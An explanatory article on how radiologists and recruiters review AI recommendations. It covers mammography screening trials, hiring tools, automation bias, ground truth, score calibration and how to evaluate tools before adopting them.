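# How doctors and recruiters oversee AI recommendations, and the information they need to do it

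## The two settings and the job of the expert user

Human oversight of artificial intelligence usually means that a person looks at a system's output before anyone acts on it. This is already common practice in medicine and recruitment. Radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, with the help of software that scores each examination for signs of cancer. Pathologists, who examine tissue samples, use similar tools. Recruiters use software that scores and ranks applicants. In each case the software produces a recommendation, meaning any output used to guide a decision, such as a score, a mark on an image, a category or a place in a ranking.

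The AI tool's recommendations go to an expert user, a professional who knows the task but did not build the tool. This person must judge the recommendations, and hospitals and employers count on them to catch the tool's mistakes.

### From a mammogram to a recall

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to breast screening every 18 to 24 months. A radiographer takes two views of each breast, and normally two radiologists read the images one after the other. European guidelines recommend this double reading because a second reader finds some cancers that a single reader misses. However, it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and many countries have a shortage of radiologists.

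The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a different procedure on about 53,000 Swedish women and compared them with a group of about the same size screened without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the steps in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. A program named Transpara analyses the images and gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all examinations at each score. Fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer at a given screening, so most women with a score of 10 do not have it. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. For examinations scored 8 or higher, the program also marks suspicious areas and gives each one a score from 1 to 98.

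The radiologist sees the overall score from the start, reads the images without the marks, and then switches the marks on. The radiologist then either records no suspicion or recalls the woman for further tests. Doubtful cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows one examination that scored 10. The program's mark circled a small mass with a spiky outline, the radiologists recalled the woman, and the tests found an invasive cancer 5 millimetres across that had not reached the lymph nodes.

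The trial's software also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, those scoring above 9.8, and the organisers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The figure of 9.8 is a threshold, the score above which a tool flags a case, and people choose thresholds for a purpose. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) lists a simulation study of the same version of Transpara that used three other thresholds. A score of 3 or below cleared the woman with no human reader, a score of 8.74 or above sent her case to consensus, and the threshold was 7.57 when the software worked alone.

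Radiologists grade how suspicious an image looks to them on their own scale, BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). In an example from *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, a grade of 3 or more led to recall. A BI-RADS grade of 3 is a doctor's judgement and is unrelated to a score of 3 from the Transpara program.

Other countries use the software differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 462,000 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each examination independently there, and a consensus conference reviews any case that either finds suspicious. The German software tags examinations that look clearly harmless as "normal". It also has a feature its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist judges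 an examination unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, the software shows an alert with the region outlined, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

### From a CV to an interview

Employers mostly use automated tools early, before any recruiter has spoken to the applicant. *Key findings* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee posts. Many employers begin with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. A wrong answer ends the application. The ICO regards this as enforcing a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. Scoring and ranking applicants does involve evaluating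 them.

*Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) describes one such pipeline in unusual detail, though it draws on interviews with only two recruiters and one developer at a firm that recruits for client companies. The client describes the vacancy, and a recruiter turns this into a job description with technical requirements. A matching tool then extracts features from the job text and from every CV in the firm's database. It compares them by closeness of meaning and by fixed rules, and combines the results in a weighted sum. A further multiplier favours candidates who live near the employer. The recruiter sees the highest-scoring candidates as a ranked list, without their scores.

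The recruiter checks the list, picks people from near the top, adds others from LinkedIn and elsewhere, and phones them. Those who do well on the call get a longer interview. The client sees only the final few and decides whom to hire.

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, the recruiter has more freedom. Recruiters there first see a list of recommended candidates, which they may work through or skip, and then search a database of over 180,000 CVs themselves (Kaya and Bogers, 2026, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*). The search screen hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender. For an average job, a recruiter views about 106 CVs and contacts about 23 people.

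In MASAI a radiologist looked at every woman's images, including those with a score of 1. A recruiter with a ranked list may never open the CVs at the bottom, and so would not catch the tool's mistakes there. The ICO suspects that some employers describe their tools as supporting a human decision when the tools actually make it, and it saw the clearest signs of this where employers reject people.

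### Developers, patients and applicants

Developers know how the tool combines its inputs but don't see the individual case, while expert users see the case but often have only a vague idea of how the tool works. At the firm that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters thought of the matching software as a search tool, while developers thought of it as a ranking tool. The recruiters also did not know that the software discards their job description whenever the client has supplied one, so rewriting theirs in those cases would not have changed the results.

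Patients and applicants are in a different position because the decision is about them and they usually cannot check the output against other evidence. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which values in a blood count most affected a diagnostic tool's result. A doctor can use the heatmap, but a patient would probably learn nothing from it. Patients and applicants need something closer to being told that a tool played a part in the decision, how the result affects them and how to contest it. The ICO found that most of the notices employers gave to candidates were too general to provide even this.

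For the expert user, transparency is information that helps them judge the tool in general or a single recommendation. How much of it people want depends on what the tool does. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) surveyed a panel of health workers, patients, software developers and others on how much transparency they would require before adopting a tool. The minimum rose with each step up in the AI's role, from informing a patient to deciding on treatment. Perceived risk peaked earlier, at triage (sorting cases by urgency or risk), which was one of Transpara's jobs in Sweden. Of the 29 who answered, 13 had never encountered the idea of AI transparency before, yet 25 rated it important or very important. The panel was small, and its members may have been more interested in the subject than most people.

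### Three kinds of information

Information about the tool covers the data it learned from, its tested accuracy and its known limits. Transpara's makers developed it using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. According to Lång and colleagues, the data included more than 10,000 cancers with biopsy results, and some of the marked regions came from earlier mammograms in which radiologists had missed a visible cancer. A radiologist can infer that the tool may pick up faint early signs, but how well it works on the hospital's own machines and patients remains an open question. The Jobindex recommender learned from candidates' positive and negative replies to recruiters' messages. A recruiter who knows this will read a high ranking partly as a sign that the candidate is likely to be interested in the job, which doesn't necessarily mean they would be good at it.

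Other information concerns a single recommendation: its score, how uncertain it is, and the reasons behind it. The Swedish radiologists had an overall score, marks and a score for each mark. The recruiters at the client-serving firm had only the order of the candidates, so they could not tell whether the first and tenth were far apart or nearly equal. Brännström and colleagues recommend showing the recruiters the tool's sub-scores.

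The last kind concerns the user's own record with the tool, meaning how often a radiologist or recruiter has followed it when it was wrong and overruled it when it was right. The German figures on accepted alerts pool the decisions of more than a hundred radiologists. An individual could learn from them only if someone broke them down by radiologist and added what later happened to the women whose alerts that radiologist rejected. Jobindex logs candidates' replies for each job, so it has some idea of how well candidates think its recruiters choose.

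### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The idea comes from aviation. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) studied it at NASA's Ames Research Center as computers took over more of the work of flying. Skitka's *Automation* tested 80 students on a simulated flight task in which an automated monitoring aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those events, compared with 0.2 for students without any aid.

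This was an omission error, in which a person misses something because the tool did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. The students also made commission errors, following about four of six false instructions even though they knew their gauges were always right.

A radiologist who sees a score of 1, relaxes and passes over a visible tumour has made an omission error. So has a recruiter who never looks below the top of the list and misses a qualified applicant with an unusual job title. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports on 1,254 women with breast cancer, 26 of whom had received the AI system's lowest score. Radiologists had found three of those 26 cancers at screening, without seeing the score; the other 23 were found later, and some may not have been visible on the mammogram.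 A radiologist makes a commission error by recalling a woman because the AI marked a harmless spot that has looked the same for years. A recruiter makes one by inviting the top-ranked candidate without noticing that the CV lacks a licence the job requires. In MASAI, it is somewhat less clear what counts as a commission error, because radiologists were instructed to recall nearly everyone in the top 1%, and one who follows a wrong flag in that group is also following the protocol.

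A related effect is anchoring, where people give too much weight to the first information they see, which here is often the tool's answer. The Swedish radiologists read the images before turning on the marks, which guards against anchoring on the marks, but the overall score was already on the screen. Jobindex shows its recommendations before the recruiter has searched for anyone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that readers' accuracy falls sharply when the AI is wrong. It describes two patterns of use. In one, clinicians form their own hypothesis first and treat the output as one more piece of evidence. In the other, the output anchors their judgement and they defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez proposes these as two ends of a continuum and has not observed them as types of doctor.

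Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance means overruling it when it is right. A German radiologist under-relies by rejecting a safety-net alert for a real cancer, and over-relies by clearing an examination because of a mistaken "normal" tag. However, in 20 cases where at least one reader used the AI viewer, the radiologists pursued an examination despite its "normal" tag, and further tests confirmed cancer. A recruiter over-relies by shortlisting an unsuitable person because of a high rank, and under-relies by passing over a highly ranked person who would have done the job well. Classifying decisions this way requires knowing whether the tool was right, which is much easier to find out in a hospital than in hiring.

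### Finding out who was right

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or tool correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. In the final MASAI results, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the tool catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* tested a tool on Danish screening images at two thresholds, one set to match the human first readers' sensitivity and the other to match their specificity.

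Working out these figures requires knowing which women had cancer, and in screening, somebody eventually records this for most women. A biopsy confirms or rules out cancer in suspicious tissue, and the Danish researchers counted a woman as healthy if she remained free of cancer for 24 months. Cancers that screening missed tend to appear later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. The Swedish researchers traced cancers through a regional cancer registry. This information comes late and has gaps. Eisemann and colleagues point out that in studies of old images, nobody can be sure whether women whom only the AI would have flagged had cancer, because no doctor sent them for tests.

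Employers have nothing like this for the candidates they reject. They can watch how a new employee performs, but they never see how a rejected candidate would have done in the job. Recruiters at an agency may not even know who was hired. Jobindex does not know which of the people it contacts get the job, and about 71% of them never reply. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) warns against reading such gaps as failures. Someone who did not apply may have missed the advertisement, not wanted the job, thought their chances were poor, or been unsuitable, and the data look the same in each case.

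Researchers therefore rely on outcomes they can observe. *Better Together* (2025) judged recruiters' shortlists by whether candidates passed a final interview with a hiring manager who did not know how they had been chosen. That is a fair test of whether recruiters and managers agree on a candidate, but the manager's verdict is another human judgement, made before the candidate starts work. Zhao and Wei make the same point about agreement between people in general, noting that recruiters disagree with one another and that their judgements may reflect old inequities. Although a hospital can, after a couple of years, use a registry to count the cancers its readers missed, an employer cannot count the good candidates it turned away, so it has to check its recruiters and tools less directly.

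## Judging a tool before it is used

Employers and hospitals can learn a good deal about a tool before they buy it. Someone in the HR team or the radiology department has to question the provider, the company that supplies the tool, and may not know where to start. Even hospital leaders may be unsure which AI tools suit their institution, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ).

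### What expert users want to know

Winter and Wilcox (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI assistant's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know at the outset what the assistant was good and bad at, what its designers had optimised it for, and what its "point of view" was. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. For example, a pathologist who knows that a colleague grades severely can allow for it.

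A team at Google then tried to write an introduction of this kind for its own prostate assistant, but could not answer some of the pathologists' questions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that pathologists asked how the assistant performed on difficult material such as crushed tissue. The team could not work this out because nobody had recorded which samples were crushed. The team paid for that labelling only later, when the model had stopped improving and they wanted to find its weak spots.

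Ordinary accuracy figures did not help the pathologists much either, because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case and so could not tell when to defer to the assistant. The team rewrote the figures as advice. Pathologists who were unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or 2 should consider the assistant's answer carefully if it was 1, because pathologists tend to grade these cancers too high. Twenty pathologists used the assistant in a later study, and in their feedback they named this advice as the most useful part of the introduction.

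The panel in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* was more mixed. Its 31 members included 11 health professionals, six patient, caregiver and parent partners, four software developers and three medical students. They met at Geneva University Hospitals for six one-hour workshops. In the first, they wrote down what they liked or disliked about AI, producing 275 comments. In the second, they sorted 26 possible transparency requirements into essential, useful and accessory. They then rated, from 1 to 10, how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in each of five uses, and rated it again after a 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and cannot do. In the last two workshops, they questioned lawyers and voted on practical solutions.

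In the sorting exercise, 84% of the panel called human review of automated decisions essential. 68% said the same of each of three other items: documentation of the training data, the model's confidence, and the factors behind a result. Only 32% considered reports on performance and bias essential, and the figure was the same for concrete examples of the tool's limits. But when the panel rated information for actual uses, these reports and examples both scored about 8.1 out of 10, above training data at 7.6. A hospital that relied only on the sorting exercise would leave out information that the same people wanted once they had a use in mind. The technical briefing barely changed the ratings.

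These are stated preferences from a mixed panel, and individual ratings varied widely. Nobody has yet checked whether doctors make better decisions with this information.

### Intended use, patients and equipment

A department should first ask what the tool is for. A good answer names the task, the people it applies to and what the user does with the result, for example "scores screening mammograms so that a second radiologist reads only the highest-scoring tenth". "Supports radiologists in detecting cancer" is a bad answer because it could mean sorting examinations, acting as a second reader or clearing women without a human reading their mammograms, and each of these uses needs different evidence.

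It also matters whether the designers meant the tool to work alone or with a person. A tool can do well overall but add little to a pathologist's work if the cases it gets right are ones any pathologist would get right. Google's team retrained its model on cases that pathologists find difficult, such as small tumours they tend to miss.

The next question is whose data the developers used and which machines produced it. A good answer breaks the data down by country, age group and equipment, and lists what is missing. "Trained on a million images" is not enough, because images from one manufacturer's scanners may not represent those from another's.

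*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes a prostate MRI study in which researchers had 5,478 scans from 13 European centres and trained models to judge how aggressive a cancer was. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. When they tested models on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol, the AUC fell by 0.05 on average. That is a moderate loss, but the drop at particular hospitals could be much larger, so a department should ask for results on its own make of scanner.

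### How the developer defined the correct answer

Developers train a tool and measure its accuracy using cases with answers they treat as correct, called the ground truth. If those answers contain a consistent mistake, the tool learns it and scores well for repeating it. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) therefore advises managers to look beyond performance reports and find out what the ground truth was.

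A biopsy is usually the strongest evidence of whether a patient has cancer, but doctors biopsy only tissue that somebody found suspicious. If a developer counts every woman without a biopsy as healthy, the developer will record missed cancers as healthy cases and count it as an error when the tool spots one. Following the women for two years, as the Danish screening researchers did, corrects much of this, but three months is too short.

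The weakest standard for testing an AI tool is another radiologist's opinion. "Accuracy" then means agreement with that radiologist. Every disagreement counts as an error by the tool, so the test cannot show that the tool is better than the radiologist.

Sometimes the best available standard is expert opinion. A biopsy can establish that a man has prostate cancer, but pathologists still have to grade it by eye, and they disagree. In such cases the provider should explain how many specialists graded each case, how often they disagreed and what information they had, rather than just calling the cases "expert-labelled".

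In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed 23 radiologists with management duties at a large American hospital as they assessed five AI tools over 11 months in 2019. The researchers sat in on 31 meetings and held 22 interviews. The managers first checked each tool's published scores, mostly AUCs, and the credentials of the experts who had labelled the data. Both looked good, and the managers then tried each tool on the hospital's own cases.

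| Tool | Published score | Developers' correct answers | Hospital's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Brain tumour outlines on MRI | 0.79 to 0.91 | Drawn by one of four experts, then revised by a neuroradiologist | Drawn by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
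| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

All five tools disappointed the managers. One complained that the tumour outline included half the patient's scalp. Some of the problems were clearly the tools' fault, but the managers also came to doubt the standard they were judging the tools against. The mammogram tool had already passed its developers' test against biopsy results, but the hospital checked it mainly against one radiologist, which is a weaker test. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often could not tell which was right. They also found that the experts who labelled the mammograms had not looked at each woman's earlier images, as any radiologist would in practice.

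The hospital hesitated over the two breast tools but went ahead with the other three, even though only opinion supported them. The managers would accept some error in measuring tumours and bone age because their existing methods were so rough. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays, so a false alarm did little harm. An error in a breast cancer diagnosis does far more harm, and the managers could not tell how many errors the breast tools would add.

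### What counts as a good candidate

Hiring has no test like a biopsy that can confirm whether a judgement was right. To train a tool on past applicants, a developer has to label each one as a good candidate or not, and the easiest way is to use the recruiters' decisions at the time. The tool then predicts whom the recruiters would have picked. If they tended to pass over people with gaps in their careers, the tool will too, and its provider can truthfully call it 90% accurate if it matches 90% of their decisions.

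Job performance is closer to what an employer wants to know, but employers have no performance data for the applicants they rejected. Performance ratings are also a manager's opinion, and they may depend on the team as much as on the person.

To answer well, the provider must therefore state exactly which event counted as success, such as "still in the job after a year with a satisfactory review", and who is missing from the data. "Our AI identifies top talent" is a bad answer, because "top talent" could mean people who did well in the job or only people whom recruiters chose in the past.

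The provider of a hiring tool built on a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, may not have trained the model on any hiring data, and may simply instruct it to compare a CV with a job description. The only labels are then those in the provider's tests, and they are the employer's best evidence of what the provider means by a good match. If the provider ran no tests, nobody has defined what counts as a correct answer.

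### Accuracy by group, failures, thresholds and updates

A tool with a good overall figure can still work badly for one group. Suppose a tool finds 90% of cancers overall, and one in ten patients with cancer belongs to a minority group. The tool could be finding 92% of cancers in the majority and only 72% in the minority. A good answer gives the sensitivity, specificity and number of cancers for each relevant group. The number of cancers matters because, in a group with only 20, one miss changes sensitivity by five percentage points. "We found no evidence of bias" is a bad answer if the provider cannot say how many people it tested.

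Providers should also be able to describe how the tool fails. A provider that claims to know of no failures probably hasn't looked for them. Some failures are mistakes no human would make. Google's prostate assistant, for example, sometimes marked one half of a gland as cancer and the other half as healthy. Without a warning, pathologists might have stopped trusting it altogether, although it was reliable in most other cases. Knowledge of such quirks was scattered among Google's engineers until the team collected it, so a department may need to speak to a provider's developers as well as its sales staff.

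Staff need to ask about the threshold separately because an AUC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many women it will recall. A good answer includes the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, and who can change that threshold. Staff should also ask what counts as a positive result. In the chest tool trial that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, managers reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many X-rays went to the front of the queue.

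Finally, a tool may change after a hospital has tested it. The American hospital's tools were frozen, and any improvement needed fresh approval from the regulator. But a product that sends CVs to another company's LLM can change overnight if that company updates the model, even if the product's provider does nothing. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends considering a new validation after any change to the model, its instructions or its interface. A good provider gives a version number, warns customers before an update and supplies new test results. A provider's claim that its system is always improving should worry a buyer, because old test results may no longer apply.

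### Questions a recruiter can put to a provider

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to write 488 questions about recruitment tools that use an outside company's LLM. They wrote them for providers who must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and have yet to try them out in user studies. Most concern matters such as logging and data protection that a recruiter can leave to others. A few are well worth asking in a sales meeting, in plainer words:

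- **What does the score measure, and how did you test that?** A good answer names the outcome and any stand-ins for it. If the tool treats a prestigious university as a sign of ability, the recruiter should know.
- **Who decided which candidates were best in your test data?** The provider should say whether they were recruiters, what criteria they followed and what happened when they disagreed. If the labels came from old hiring decisions, ask how the provider dealt with past recruiters' mistakes.
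- **Which applicants can the tool not handle properly?** Possible answers include people with foreign qualifications, CVs in certain languages and unusual page layouts. The recruiter also needs to know whether a warning appears when such a CV arrives.
- **Which jobs did you test it on?** A tool that works for engineers may not work for executives.
- **How will I know when two candidates are too close to separate?** A provider that has thought about this will show them as tied or in the same band. A strict ranking from 1 to 50 suggests a precision that the scores may not have.
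- **Whom does the screen leave out?** If the tool drops candidates before the recruiter sees the list, there should be a way to see them.
- **Whose language model is it, and what happens when they change it?** The provider should be able to describe how it checks that the same CV still gets about the same score.

Some providers will be unable to answer the last question fully. As Punzi and colleagues explain, companies that make LLMs only have to share part of their documentation with the firms that build on them, and can withhold trade secrets. A provider that admits this and shows its own test results is in a better position than one that passes on the LLM maker's assurances.

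### Trying the tool out silently

Even a provider that answers every question well can only describe how the tool performed elsewhere. A published accuracy figure applies to one version of the tool, one group of patients and one definition of the correct answer. The managers testing the bone age tool, for instance, wondered whether its developers had learned to read hand X-rays by a different standard from theirs. The figure also doesn't show how well the tool will work with a new hospital's scanners or its doctors' habits. It doesn't show what share of the tool's alarms will be real either, because that share falls where the disease is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

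A hospital can find out some of this by running the tool on its own past cases. Staff choose examinations whose outcomes they now know, run them through the tool at the planned threshold, and compare its results with the outcomes and the radiologists' original decisions. They then review each case where the tool and the radiologists disagreed.

The test needs many cancers to measure the tool's sensitivity reliably. An ordinary run of 1,000 screening examinations would contain fewer than ten, and missing one would cut the measured sensitivity by more than ten points. The hospital therefore needs to add known cancers from its archive, including some that its radiologists missed. Even with 100 cancers and a sensitivity of around 80%, the margin of error is still about eight points either way. The hospital should use a separate, ordinary run of examinations to estimate false alarms, because in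 a set with so many cancers, a larger share of the tool's alarms would be correct than in normal use.

The next step is to run the tool on new patients while hiding its output from the doctors treating them. Researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out that live cases include the real mix of patients, image quality and working conditions, which old data may lack. An NHS project that used AI to look for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays began this way, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Staff reviewed the hidden results and used them to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

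Silent trials have no agreed rules. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found hospitals differ hugely in how they run these trials and what they measure. If a provider says its tool has passed a silent trial, a buyer should ask how many cases it covered and how the organisers decided who was right.

A silent trial hides the tool's output from doctors, which protects patients from the tool's mistakes. But it also means the trial cannot test for automation bias, that is, whether radiologists will follow the tool when it is wrong. To test that, the hospital needs a supervised pilot in which doctors see the output, best run only after the silent trial has gone well.

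An HR team can test a tool on old vacancies, preferably ones the provider did not use in training. The team runs the original applications through the tool and compares its ranking with the recruiters' shortlist. Close agreement may only mean that the tool reproduces the recruiters' habits, so the disagreements are more informative. The team can check where the tool ranked people who were hired and did well. It can also mix some low-ranked CVs with high-ranked ones, remove the ranks, and ask recruiters who were not involved at the time whom they would interview. If they repeatedly choose low-ranked candidates, the tool is giving low ranks to people the firm would want to meet.

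LLM-based tools can be tested with even less effort. The team can submit the same CV several times, then again with a different layout but the same content. If the candidate moves from 5th to 40th, the recruiter learns that the ranking depends on something other than the CV's content, which an accuracy figure would not have shown.

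## Reading the output of a cancer-detection tool

A cancer-detection tool shows radiologists its results as a few numbers and outlines on a mammogram. Radiologists can easily infer too much from a high number, and perhaps even more easily from an image with no marks.

### What the screen shows and leaves out

Most of these tools search every view of each breast, score each region that looks suspicious, and use those region scores to produce an overall score. In Lunit INSIGHT MMG, which *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* tested on Danish screening images, the highest region score in each breast becomes the score for that breast, and the higher of the two breast scores becomes the score for the examination. Hologic's Genius AI Detection also uses the highest region score as the overall score. A woman with one region scoring 87 therefore gets the same overall score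 as a woman with regions scoring 87, 85 and 80. The radiologist has to look at the region scores to tell the two apart.

Transpara marks suspicious regions, while Lunit's program lays a heatmap over the image and prints a score for each breast. The tools also differ in when physicians are supposed to view the output, according to the summaries the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes for each tool it clears for sale. Physicians using Lunit's program are supposed to complete their own first reading before viewing its output (FDA, 2026), while those using Transpara 2.1 can choose when to look (FDA, 2024).

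A tool can leave an image unmarked even when it has found a suspicious region. In MASAI, Transpara showed marks only from an examination score of 8 upwards, which left out regions scoring 42 or less out of 98. A radiologist looking at an unmarked image therefore could not tell whether the software had found nothing or had found a region scoring 40. Lång and colleagues limited the marks because too many could distract radiologists or lead them to recall more healthy women. ProFound Detection 4.0, another American tool, shows at most three marks per view, according to its FDA (2024) summary; the previous version had no limit.

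The software sometimes fails to score an examination. In MASAI, this happened to 368 examinations in the AI group (0.7%). A missing score is not evidence of low risk, so a display should make it look different from a low score.

### Why a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer

Hologic's software gives each examination a score out of 100. It compares each region with a database of confirmed cancers, and a score close to 100 means that the region looks more suspicious than most of those cancers. In *Understanding Case Scores in 3D™ AI CAD*, Kshirsagar and Smith (2024), who both work for Hologic, warn that the score is not a probability, so a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. They used scores from a separate test database to estimate how often women with a given score would have cancer among 100,000 American women at screening, about 510 of whom have cancer.

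| Overall score | Women | Women with cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53,998 | 19 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 to 25 | 9,989 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 26 to 50 | 22,697 | 168 | 1 in 135 |
| 51 to 75 | 8,919 | 149 | 1 in 60 |
| 76 to 100 | 4,397 | 164 | 1 in 27 |

A score of 87 falls in the top band, where just under 4% of women have cancer. That is about seven times the average risk, though far below 87%. But about two thirds of the cancers have scores of 75 or less, and the band from 26 to 50 contains slightly more of them than the top band.

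In the test database, 32.1% of the cancers scored in the top band, above 75, compared with 4.3% of the examinations without cancer. A score this high is therefore about 7.5 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. Before anyone looks at the images, the odds that a woman has cancer are about 1 to 195. Multiplying by 7.5 gives odds of about 1 to 26 for a woman who scores in the top band, which means about one in 27 such women has cancer.

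The starting odds of 1 to 195 apply to women who come for screening. In a clinic where one woman in ten has cancer, perhaps because many have found a lump, the odds start at 1 to 9. If the tool spread its scores the same way there, its 7.5 would still apply, and a score above 75 would mean about a 45% chance of cancer.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 200 women a 5% chance of cancer, about ten of them will have it. A hospital can check calibration by grouping past examinations by score and counting the cancers in each group. A tool can rank women perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gave every woman with cancer a 20% chance and every healthy woman a 10% chance, its AUC would be 1, but both percentages would be wrong.

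The labels on the screen don't make clear what a score means. ProFound Detection gives its scores as percentages, which its maker describes as the algorithm's confidence that a finding is malignant, but the maker also calls the region scores "relative". Lunit tells users that its scale is not linear, so a region scoring 90 is not three times as suspicious as one scoring 30, and that the score does not measure how dangerous a cancer is. Lunit's default threshold is 0.1, or 10%, so even a score of 12% counts as suspicious.

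Transpara ranks examinations on a scale from 1 to 10. Its makers call the score "calibrated", but they mean only that they aimed to give each score to a tenth of examinations. The split is approximate, and only 7.2% of examinations in MASAI's AI group scored 10. In the trial's interim results, which cover the first 40,000 women in that group, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 women with a score of 10, one in 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and about one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. They found it in more than one in four women ranked in the top 1%.

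These figures apply to one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 737 cancers found at screening. With the newer version, 58 cancers rose to a score of 10, while 11 dropped from 10 to a lower score. One examination went from 5 to 10. The update was an improvement overall, but a radiologist used to the older version would have to relearn what a score of 9 usually means.

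### What a flag means among 10,000 women

If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, it flags 54 of the women with cancer. It also flags 10% of the 9,940 healthy women, or 994. Of the 1,048 women it flags, 54 have cancer, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are cancer, is about 5%. The tool misses the other 6 cancers, which are among the 8,952 women it does not flag.

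A radiologist looking at a flagged image needs to know the chance that this woman has cancer, which is 5%. That figure is easy to confuse with the tool's 90% sensitivity, which is the share of women with cancer whom the tool flags.

A 5% chance of cancer is nearly nine times the average for these women, so a flagged region deserves a careful look and a comparison with earlier mammograms. But a flag alone is a poor reason to recall someone. Recalling every flagged woman would mean recalling more than 10% of those screened, about five times the rate in MASAI. The radiologist should expect to dismiss roughly 19 flags out of 20, and may come to dismiss the one real cancer out of habit.

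Knowing what false alarms tend to look like helps radiologists interpret a high risk score. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening*, a Norwegian study, reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI models had both placed in the top 5% for risk, from women who were not diagnosed with breast cancer in the next six years. In about 70% of them, the models had marked only calcifications, small deposits of calcium. Among 120 equally high-scoring mammograms that did show cancer, the most common feature was a mass with a spiky outline. But radiologists can't dismiss calcifications on this basis, because calcifications are also a typical sign of early cancers still confined to the milk ducts.

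The six missed cancers are harder to guard against. They amount to one in about 1,500 unflagged examinations, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would come across about three such cancers among nearly 4,500 unflagged examinations. The radiologist can reasonably spend less time on an unflagged image than on a flagged one, but still has to search all of it, because the tool does not mark these cancers.

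Some cancers that the tool scores low may be impossible to see on the screening image. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviewed 46 cancers that doctors had diagnosed between screenings. At the earlier screening, 19 of them had received a low AI score, between 1 and 7. Radiologists who knew about the later cancers reexamined the old images and found no sign of cancer in 12 of the 19. The other seven showed at least a faint sign that a careful reader might have caught.

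In this example, 99.93% of the unflagged women are healthy. This share, called the negative predictive value, is high largely because 99.4% of all the women are healthy.

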